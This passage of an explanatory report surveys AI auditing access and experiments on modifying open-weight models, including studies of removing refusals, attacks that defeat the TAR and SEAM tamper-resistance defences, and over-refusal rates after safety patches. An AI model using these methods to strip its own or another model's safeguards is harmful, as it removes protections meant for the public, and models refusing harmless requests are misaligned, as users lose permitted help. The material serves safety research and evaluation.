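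In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act adds a criminal risk by prohibiting unauthorised access to computers, though courts have narrowed this risk. In 2020, a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking websites' terms to test for discrimination. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not violate the Act by misusing information they are entitled to access. These rulings don't prevent civil suits, which can cost a small organisation a great deal even when they fail. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed.

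In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Protection from lawsuits alone would not be enough, because researchers who lose their accounts cannot continue testing.

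Testers who find a flaw need somewhere to report it. In software security, researchers commonly tell the manufacturer in private and publish after an agreed period, which gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer. The centre would help because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

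Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety. Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who respect conditions such as leaving users' data alone and following the company's disclosure policy. Such a policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears among rules for evaluators the company has given access to, so it may not protect someone who opens an ordinary account and starts testing.

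### Deep access or independence

Companies object that deep access exposes trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that even an ordinary API lets people work out some features of a model, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. These risks are real, but they are a weak reason to refuse auditors the kind of access that paying customers already have. The objection is stronger for training methods and details of computing power, which Anthropic lists as commercially sensitive. To protect this information, an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and the company can limit what is published. The company may also be able to limit the access itself, since access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiment.

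Privacy matters most when auditors want to read users' conversations, but many audits don't need them. The Hugging Face investigators studied agents doing test exercises, and hiring audits can use invented applicants. When an audit does need real records, the auditor could run a program on the company's servers and take away only totals, although the company could still tamper with the records beforehand.

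When an audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor. Among other conditions for independence, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too close to Anthropic to meet the standard for a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

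The criticism about revocable access is the hardest to answer because it applies even to honest evaluators. METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, which is evidence of independence so far. But an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to phrase its findings gently, and readers cannot tell whether it did.

Financial auditors also check accounts against an agreed set of rules, which AI evaluators lack. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the terms "auditing" and "verifying" imply more than the science can support, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, was writing in a personal capacity. If experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a conclusion from a few people who have seen it is less useful than it would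 be in accounting, and it matters more that the evidence is published.

Independent testers with ordinary accounts, by contrast, choose their own questions, can publish all their evidence and lose little if a company dislikes the result. Many of them can test the same product and check each other's work. But they could not have discovered the agents' message board, because it was inside OpenAI's systems, and they can't examine a model that a company uses only internally. Investigating either requires the company to give someone internal access.

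Who decides on redactions is a separate question from who does the audit. At present the company decides, and METR can only disclose that something important is missing. A regulator or an arbitrator acceptable to both sides could instead read the disputed passages and rule on whether publishing them would help competitors or attackers. This would protect genuine secrets without leaving the decision to the audited company.

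The SAFE AI Act, another proposal that Transformer describes, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not simply revoke their access. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

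## Experiments in repairing and redirecting open-weight models after release

Anyone with the skill and hardware can try to fix a fault in their own copy of an open-weight model, as Karvonen and Marks did with biased hiring decisions. The methods differ in how much of the model they change, how much computing power they need and what else they damage.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and lets every weight change. It is the most flexible method and usually needs the most computing resources. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores the latest adjustment to each weight and running averages of earlier ones, while running the finished model takes about 2. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 gigabytes to run but 128 to fine-tune.

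A small dataset can be enough to redirect a model. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included little or no Chinese state media. After researchers trained it on 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

A low-rank adapter, the add-on that LoRA trains, reduces the cost by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices beside them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

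*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, while *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number of new values is

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

or 0.8% of the original. Only these values need the extra memory for training, and the user can remove the adapter to get the original model back. In exchange, the adapter is less flexible. Whatever the input, it can shift the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. That is often enough for a new style or a narrow task, but it may not be enough for a large body of new knowledge.

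### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. At a chosen layer, the software adds a fixed vector to each activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength. To find *v* for flattery, for example, researchers collect questions, each with a flattering answer and a frank one. They run the model on both answers, subtract the frank activation from the flattering one, and average the differences over all questions.

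Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two questions gave the differences (2, 0) and (4, 2). Then *v* would be (3, 1). Setting α to −1 subtracts (3, 1) from every activation, which should make the answers less flattering. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and too large an α pushes them far outside their normal range.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering reduces the ability of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and invented facts, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and the results still ruled out a loss larger than the limit.

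Only 37.5% of the settings survived at the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some failures at 1 point may come from the size of the tests. Suppose steering changes 4% of answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the margin of error is about ±1 point, so the setting would fail about half the time. The behavioural changes themselves carried over well to new questions.

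Surviving settings could still damage abilities that the three tests did not cover, and a change in multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text. The damage also depends on which behaviour is steered. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering barely affected reasoning, with side effects below 2% in every case. Steering refusals had much wider effects, and models steered to refuse less also became more sycophantic. Steering models away from inventing facts usually had few side effects, but in two small models one version of it made political views and implicit bias fluctuate widely.

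Raj found that the similarity between two directions only modestly predicted such side effects before the model was run, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which it predicted them poorly. Similarity might be expected to predict them because, if two directions point the same way, steering along one should affect the other behaviour too.

Even similar directions can differ in usefulness. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a variant called activation capping, which changes an activation only when it passes a limit along a chosen direction. The paper compares two directions that point almost the same way in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. One was worse at preventing harmful answers and reduced the models' abilities more, particularly in Qwen.

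### Editing single facts

Sometimes a user wants to change one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and nothing else. Editing methods look for the place in the model where a mention of the company leads to the name. Let *k* be the vector that a weight matrix receives when the text mentions the company, and let *r* be the output that would lead the model to give the new name. The simplest edit is

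*W*′ = *W* + (*r* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

With this change, the input *k* produces exactly *r*. An input at right angles to *k* produces the same output as before. But if another company's vector overlaps halfway with *k*, its output changes half as much as the output for *k*, so the model may give a wrong answer about that company. Practical methods reduce this spillover by accounting for the inputs the matrix usually receives.

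Editing a fact in a model takes little computing power, but the edit can be too narrow. After an edit to the name of a company's chief executive, for example, the model may give the new name when asked who runs the company but the old one when asked to draft a letter from the chief executive. Anyone who edits a model therefore has to test the edited fact in several forms, as well as facts that should have stayed the same.

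### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or a skill from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested several unlearning methods on open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl. A successful method had to remove the target, resist attempts to restore it and leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods did all three.

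In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to withhold geographical facts. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the trained copies to judge each one with a yes or no. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. An attacker would have gained nothing from this method, because the weaker model's own most frequent answer was right slightly more often than the copies' picks over all 159 facts. But the experiment shows that a model's refusal to answer is poor evidence that it has forgotten the answer.

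Training meant to suppress the knowledge itself had a similar result. Proud and Fram tried 24 settings of a method called RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on the target subject. With the deepest edits, the models chose the correct sentence completion only 47% to 60% of the time but still identified every fact in yes-or-no questions. All 24 settings also damaged other abilities beyond the permitted limits.

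Proud and Fram found it hard to reduce Qwen3-8B's ability to solve Perl problems by a chosen amount. When they edited all 36 layers of the model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. They tried to stop five further runs at the right moment, but three damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before removing enough of its Perl ability. They then added Bash to the examples the model was meant to keep handling normally, but all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

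Editing a single layer worked better. In all five runs, the edit removed about half of the model's Perl ability while keeping damage to Python, Bash and general text within the limits. However, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in every run.

Proud and Fram also found that saving a model can undo part of the unlearning. Training software usually keeps weights as 32-bit numbers, but developers often publish them in a less precise 16-bit format. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves the weight by less than half that distance, saving the model rounds it back to its old value. In some early runs, the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the copy still in training. A follow-up on several methods was inconclusive, so it is unclear how large the problem is in general. Developers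 who test only the training copy may be testing a different model from the one they publish.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with no further training. The models must have the same structure, and merging usually works best when they descend from the same original. One common form adds the difference between two models to a third:

θ_new = θ + γ(θ₁ − θ₂)

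where each θ stands for all the weights of one model. To restore lost safeguards, θ can be a fine-tuned model, θ₁ the developer's official version with its safety training, and θ₂ a version without it. Suppose a particular weight is 0.47 in the fine-tuned model, 0.50 in the official version and 0.46 in the one without safety training. With γ at 0.5, it becomes 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.49.

The arithmetic takes little compute, but the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ may include more than the effects of safety training, and the merged model includes half of that whole difference. A merge is also harder to undo than an adapter unless the user keeps the original file, because it can change every weight.

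### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do something harmless, such as write code or fill in forms. Their examples rarely include dangerous requests, so nothing in the new training preserves the model's refusals. The same weights contribute to refusals and to other tasks, so training for one can disturb the other. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning has brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

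Fine-tuning can harm a model's behavior on subjects far from the new training data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured how far safeguards had changed in models that people had fine-tuned and shared publicly. It used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in total and gave each model four scores out of 100. The scores measured how well the model resisted harmful requests in general, how well it resisted requests for help with cyberattacks, how often it accepted harmless requests, and its knowledge and reasoning.

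Eight small models derived from Llama 3.2 1B scored on average 4.9 points lower than Meta's official version on general safety and 4.8 points lower on cyberattacks. But one of the eight was Meta's own pretrained model, which had never received the official version's safety training. Excluding that model reduces the average gaps to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

One model fine-tuned to operate other software lost 5.7 points on general safety, while Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. Some of the models were deliberately unsafe, and Han and Takahashi chose from well-documented models instead of sampling at random. Their averages therefore don't show how much safety a typical fine-tuned model loses.

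Four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Their score for accepting such requests fell from 46.4 to 26.3, although their average safety score was slightly higher than the official model's. One of the four, Sushi-Coder, also lost 13.5 points on general safety.

Neither a model's accompanying description nor a quick check of its internals predicted these changes well. Han and Takahashi compared the direction associated with refusal in each fine-tuned model with the same direction in its official version. The two directions were almost identical for Sushi-Coder, even though that model's average over the four scores had fallen by 13.8 points.

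Anyone who modifies a model therefore has to test its safety again, and a few dozen prompts won't be enough. They would need about 1,550 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safety from 56% to 51%. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce that number.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, also built a patch called the Safety Direction Adapter to restore the lost safeguards. It uses the same kind of direction as steering but stores the result as a small change to the weights.

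They start with the official version of a model and run it on harmful and harmless prompts without generating any answers. At each layer, they record the activation at the end of every prompt, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to a direction *v* of length one. They then change two weight matrices in that layer:

*W*′ = *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

In the small models, λ was 0.2, so the patch makes the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* 20% larger and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part was 3, it becomes 3.6, and if it was 0, it stays 0. Ordinary steering instead adds the same amount to every activation.

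The method uses only averages and multiplication, with no training. Computing the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The change has rank 1, so users can load and remove it like any other low-rank adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it would take 8,192 values. One patch also works for every model fine-tuned from the same official version.

The table shows the average scores before and after the patch. Higher is better in every row.

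| Score | Official Llama | Fine-tuned | Patched | Official Qwen | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Accepts harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

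The patch raised the Llama models' general safety score by 8.5 points, to above the official version's, and recovered about 55% of the loss in their overall average. It did not restore their lost knowledge and reasoning, though the official Llama model scored so low on those tests that they are a weak measure.

The patch also made wrongful refusals slightly more common. The Llama models refused 70.0% of harmless requests without the patch and 72.1% with it. These rates are high partly because the tests include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The Qwen models' main problem had already been excessive refusal, and the patch made it slightly worse.

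The patch had worse side effects in larger models. In models derived from Qwen3.5 27B, it raised general safety by 5.6 points, but wrongful refusals rose from 58.9% to 66.5% and knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.5 points. The overall average fell slightly.

Safety scores alone can be misleading, because a patch may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Han and Takahashi also tried a stronger version of their patch that used one direction for the whole model. It raised the small Qwen models' safety score on cyberattacks by 26.8 points, to 86.8, but the models then refused about 95% of harmless requests.

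The patch was compared with two existing methods on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, a form of steering, raised general safety by 5.8 points but cut the acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points and knowledge and reasoning by 6.2. RESTA, which uses the kind of merging described above, raised safety by 5.9 points and acceptance by 1.6, and lowered knowledge and reasoning by 0.5. Its overall average matched the patch's. Someone who cares most about harmful requests might choose the patch, while RESTA would suit someone who also wants fewer wrongful refusals.

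Three of the eight Llama models scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower overall after the patch, and these losses are again not visible in the average. Han and Takahashi recomputed the directions for one of the three, Vikhr-Instruct, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, and the overall effect changed from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

The figures are uncertain because three language models graded the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Certain judges, used alone, scored the small models as less safe with the patch. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the size of the gains as approximate. The prompts used to build the patch came from the same tests as those used to score it, and nobody tried to find prompts that would defeat it. Han and Takahashi plan to review the patches for possible misuse before publishing them, because related directions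 can also weaken safeguards.

### R1 1776, seen from both ends

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids many subjects that China's government considers sensitive. Part of this behaviour comes from the model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that separate filters in DeepSeek's official app also interrupt or overwrite answers.

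On February 18, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made it. Experts identified about 300 subjects censored in China, and Perplexity built a program to recognise text about them in several languages. Perplexity used the program to select 40,000 prompts, then discarded any that contained personal information. It produced a factual answer to each remaining prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on the results. According to The Decoder, Perplexity did not disclose its sources for the answers. Outsiders therefore can't check the training material for errors or new biases.

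Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says that its reasoning remained intact. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human and AI judges. The judges rated every answer uncensored, whereas the original model had censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive questions. Scores on four standard tests hardly changed. The largest difference was on a mathematics competition, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%.

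With no refusals in 1,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the refusal rate for questions like those in the test. This limit applies only to the file that Perplexity tested.

The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, got different results when it tried the free version of R1 1776 on Perplexity's service in early March. The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese were largely unchanged. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and praised the Chinese government's record in Xinjiang.

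Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched more systematically for the remaining refusals. Their program gets the model to name sensitive subjects and uses each one to find more, so it can find refusals that whoever wrote a fixed list of questions would not expect. It then has the model write six requests about each subject and counts the subject as refused if the model declines at least half the time. They first tried the program on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, and it found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that the model had learned to refuse.

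They then searched a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights instead of 671 billion, and compared a full-precision copy with one compressed to 8 bits per weight. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, including censorship, human rights and Taiwan. The full-precision copy refused none of them. When asked to explain the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision copy described the protests, while the compressed copy said it could not answer.

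Perplexity's own service behaved like the compressed copy. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the service ran a compressed version, although the company had evaluated an uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Retraining may have changed some weights so little that compression erased part of the change, much as saving did in Proud and Fram's unlearning experiments. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not search the main 671-billion-weight version, so compression might have a stronger or weaker effect on it.

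Compression could also explain the China Media Project's results, since the project tested the service before the fix. But the two groups looked for different things. A search for refusals can miss a model that repeats the government's position on Taiwan, because that model has still answered the question. Finding out whether retraining had removed the slant would require comparing the full-precision and compressed copies on the same questions in both Chinese and English.

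Perplexity's original test may have been accurate for the copy it examined, but the company still had to repeat it after compression, in every language it offered and through the service customers used. Anyone who adds an adapter, merges in another model or changes the number format also has to repeat their tests this way.

### What a later change cannot reach

None of these methods lets an outsider repair a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Steering requires access to activations, while editing, unlearning and merging require the weights. Fine-tuning through a company's API produces a separate version and does not change the model everyone else uses. Similarly, Perplexity could retrain its own copy of R1 but could not change the model or the filters in DeepSeek's app.

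Repairing an open model doesn't fix copies already in use. The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's R1 1776 lists 12 compressed versions and 11 further fine-tuned ones. The company's repair to its own service didn't change copies running on other people's computers, so their users have to check for themselves whether the refusals have returned.

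## Experiments on whether safeguards survive modification

When Perplexity compressed R1 1776, some of the refusals it had trained out of the model came back by accident. Someone with the weights on their own computer can try to undo a safeguard deliberately, as often as they like. Researchers call the effort needed to undo a safeguard its tamper resistance. Developers can try to build tamper resistance into a finished model, or they can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has less to recover.

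### Measuring tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, researchers attack a model themselves and record what the attack used and what it achieved. They count a fine-tuning attack in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model has processed a batch of text. The total amount of text is

tokens = steps × passages per step × tokens per passage

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens per step. Their largest attacks used 305 million tokens, or just under 10,000 steps.

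Such an attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $140 at a rental price of $4 an hour each. The text probably cost much more. It came from 24,453 biology documents, part of a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text, and that dangerous material would be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute. Casper and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether obtaining data would be a serious obstacle. In any case, only the first attacker has to pay, because they can publish the modified model for everyone else.

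The other half of the measurement is how much ability the attack brings back. One way to express this is

recovery = (score after attack − score with safeguard) / (score without safeguard − score with safeguard)

Suppose a model scores 45% on a test of dangerous knowledge, a safeguard lowers this to 25%, and 500 steps of fine-tuning raise it to 35%. The fine-tuning has recovered half of the lost ability. A claim that a model "resists 500 steps" means little without the share of ability recovered and the kind of attack used, because a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning may fail against a much simpler attack.

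### Defences built into a finished model

Developers who test their own defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues (2026), when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

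TAR and SEAM are two defences designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning. TAR rehearses the attack during training. It simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would still refuse. If θ stands for the weights and *a*(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack *a*, TAR tries to minimise

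average over attacks of harm(*a*(θ))

SEAM instead tries to make the attack ruin the model. During training, the gradient of an error is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase that error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, *g*ₕ, with the gradient for ordinary ones, *g*ₒ, and pushes their cosine similarity towards −1:

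cos = (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ) / (|*g*ₕ| |*g*ₒ|)

At −1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so a small training step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Both defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model something. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) questioned this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, because a pretrained model already has a lot of harmful knowledge and an attacker may only need to stop it refusing. They tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, separately and together, on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the defences. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, first with no attack and then with the most successful one.

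| Set of requests | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its figures are less certain. The model with TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench requests even before an attack, and the paper reports 33% in one comparison but 77% in another for what should be the same single attack on that set.

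The success rates somewhat favour the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of one attack on each request and counted a success if any version worked. Ten versions chosen in advance still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, which doesn't establish that the answer was correct or useful. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of both defences, and a more careful version might hold up better. They propose adding one of the simple attacks to the training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

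The results fit Proud and Fram's finding that models trained to refuse geography questions could still recognise the right answers. A defence that leaves knowledge in the model has to block every route to it, including ones its designers did not prepare for.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with most of the passages related to biological threats removed. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered one.

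The filter first searched every document for terms typical of the dangerous subject and passed the more than 90% that contained fewer than two. In one version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another, during the last part of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

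The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

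On this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading. They also resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Earlier work had found it the most tamper-resistant method. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. People who modify a circuit-broken model with no harmful intent could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without noticing. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, which they considered expensive and unreliable, or SEAM, so the tenfold advantage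 was not measured against either method.

The simple attacks that defeated TAR and SEAM would probably achieve less against a model that never learned the relevant facts. Stopping a model from refusing doesn't teach it those facts. The attacker has to find them and train the model on them, so the price of data matters much more than it does when removing a trained refusal.

Only whoever does the pretraining has this advantage. Someone who downloads a finished model can suppress its knowledge of a subject, but can't reliably remove that knowledge as thoroughly as leaving the material out of pretraining would. Suppression may be enough for a school or company that controls its own copy, because nobody is trying to undo it. If it publishes the copy, anyone can try.

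### What filtering does not prevent

A model trained without dangerous information can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the summary.

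O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model. Casper and colleagues (2026) add that filtering may also help because a model that knows nothing about a subject may search badly, just as human novices are worse than experts at finding answers in a field. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data also works better against knowledge than against general behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to tamper with. They suggest that a model can easily relearn to produce insults or agree to harmful requests because neither takes precise knowledge. By contrast, a method for growing a particular virus depends on details that appear in relatively few documents.

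They also tried to teach models false biology by having a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and adding the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess which answers looked plausible.

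Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused filters meant to remove hazardous content and also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. With their refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. A likely reason is that facts repeated in many documents remain in the data after half of those documents are removed. The comparison is loose, however, because the models also differed in other ways.

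The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from small models and one scientific subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained as chat assistants and were less capable than other open models of their size. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar idea on one of the most capable open-weight models. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real flaws in software:

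| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

A comparison of the two versions of K3.1 Pro shows that the cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But even with the cuts, the new training raised the score by 47.7 points over K3, compared with 57.2 points without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

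One explanation is that hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails and try again when an attempt fails. It practises the same skills when it learns to repair software. If so, a developer could remove much more hacking ability only by making the model a worse programmer, which Moonshot did not do. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

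The timing of the cuts may also matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the cuts presumably applied to the later training and left in place whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks in pretraining. If so, the result is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have achieved by filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The filter may also have missed relevant material. Moonshot could help separate these explanations by publishing how much the filter removed and the scores after a stricter cut.

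The drop is also not evidence of tamper resistance, because the published figures don't show how much of the lost 9.5 points fine-tuning would restore. The version without the cuts reached 90.5%, so an attacker with suitable data would know that the same design can score higher. The model's size offers some protection, since full fine-tuning would take about 48 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per weight, though an adapter would need much less.

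Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it reported that the released K3.1 Pro was less capable than DeepSeek's model. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could therefore download the DeepSeek model instead. One developer's restraint has little effect on misuse while a comparable open model is available without similar limits.

### Testing for the worst case before release

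Testing an open-weight model as released may greatly underestimate what outsiders can make it do by modifying it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it, it scored above the human experts.

That experiment was part of a worst-case test in which OpenAI modified its own model as a capable attacker might, before releasing the weights in August 2025. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical experts, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, on 264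 hacking exercises. They didn't release either version.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the best open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

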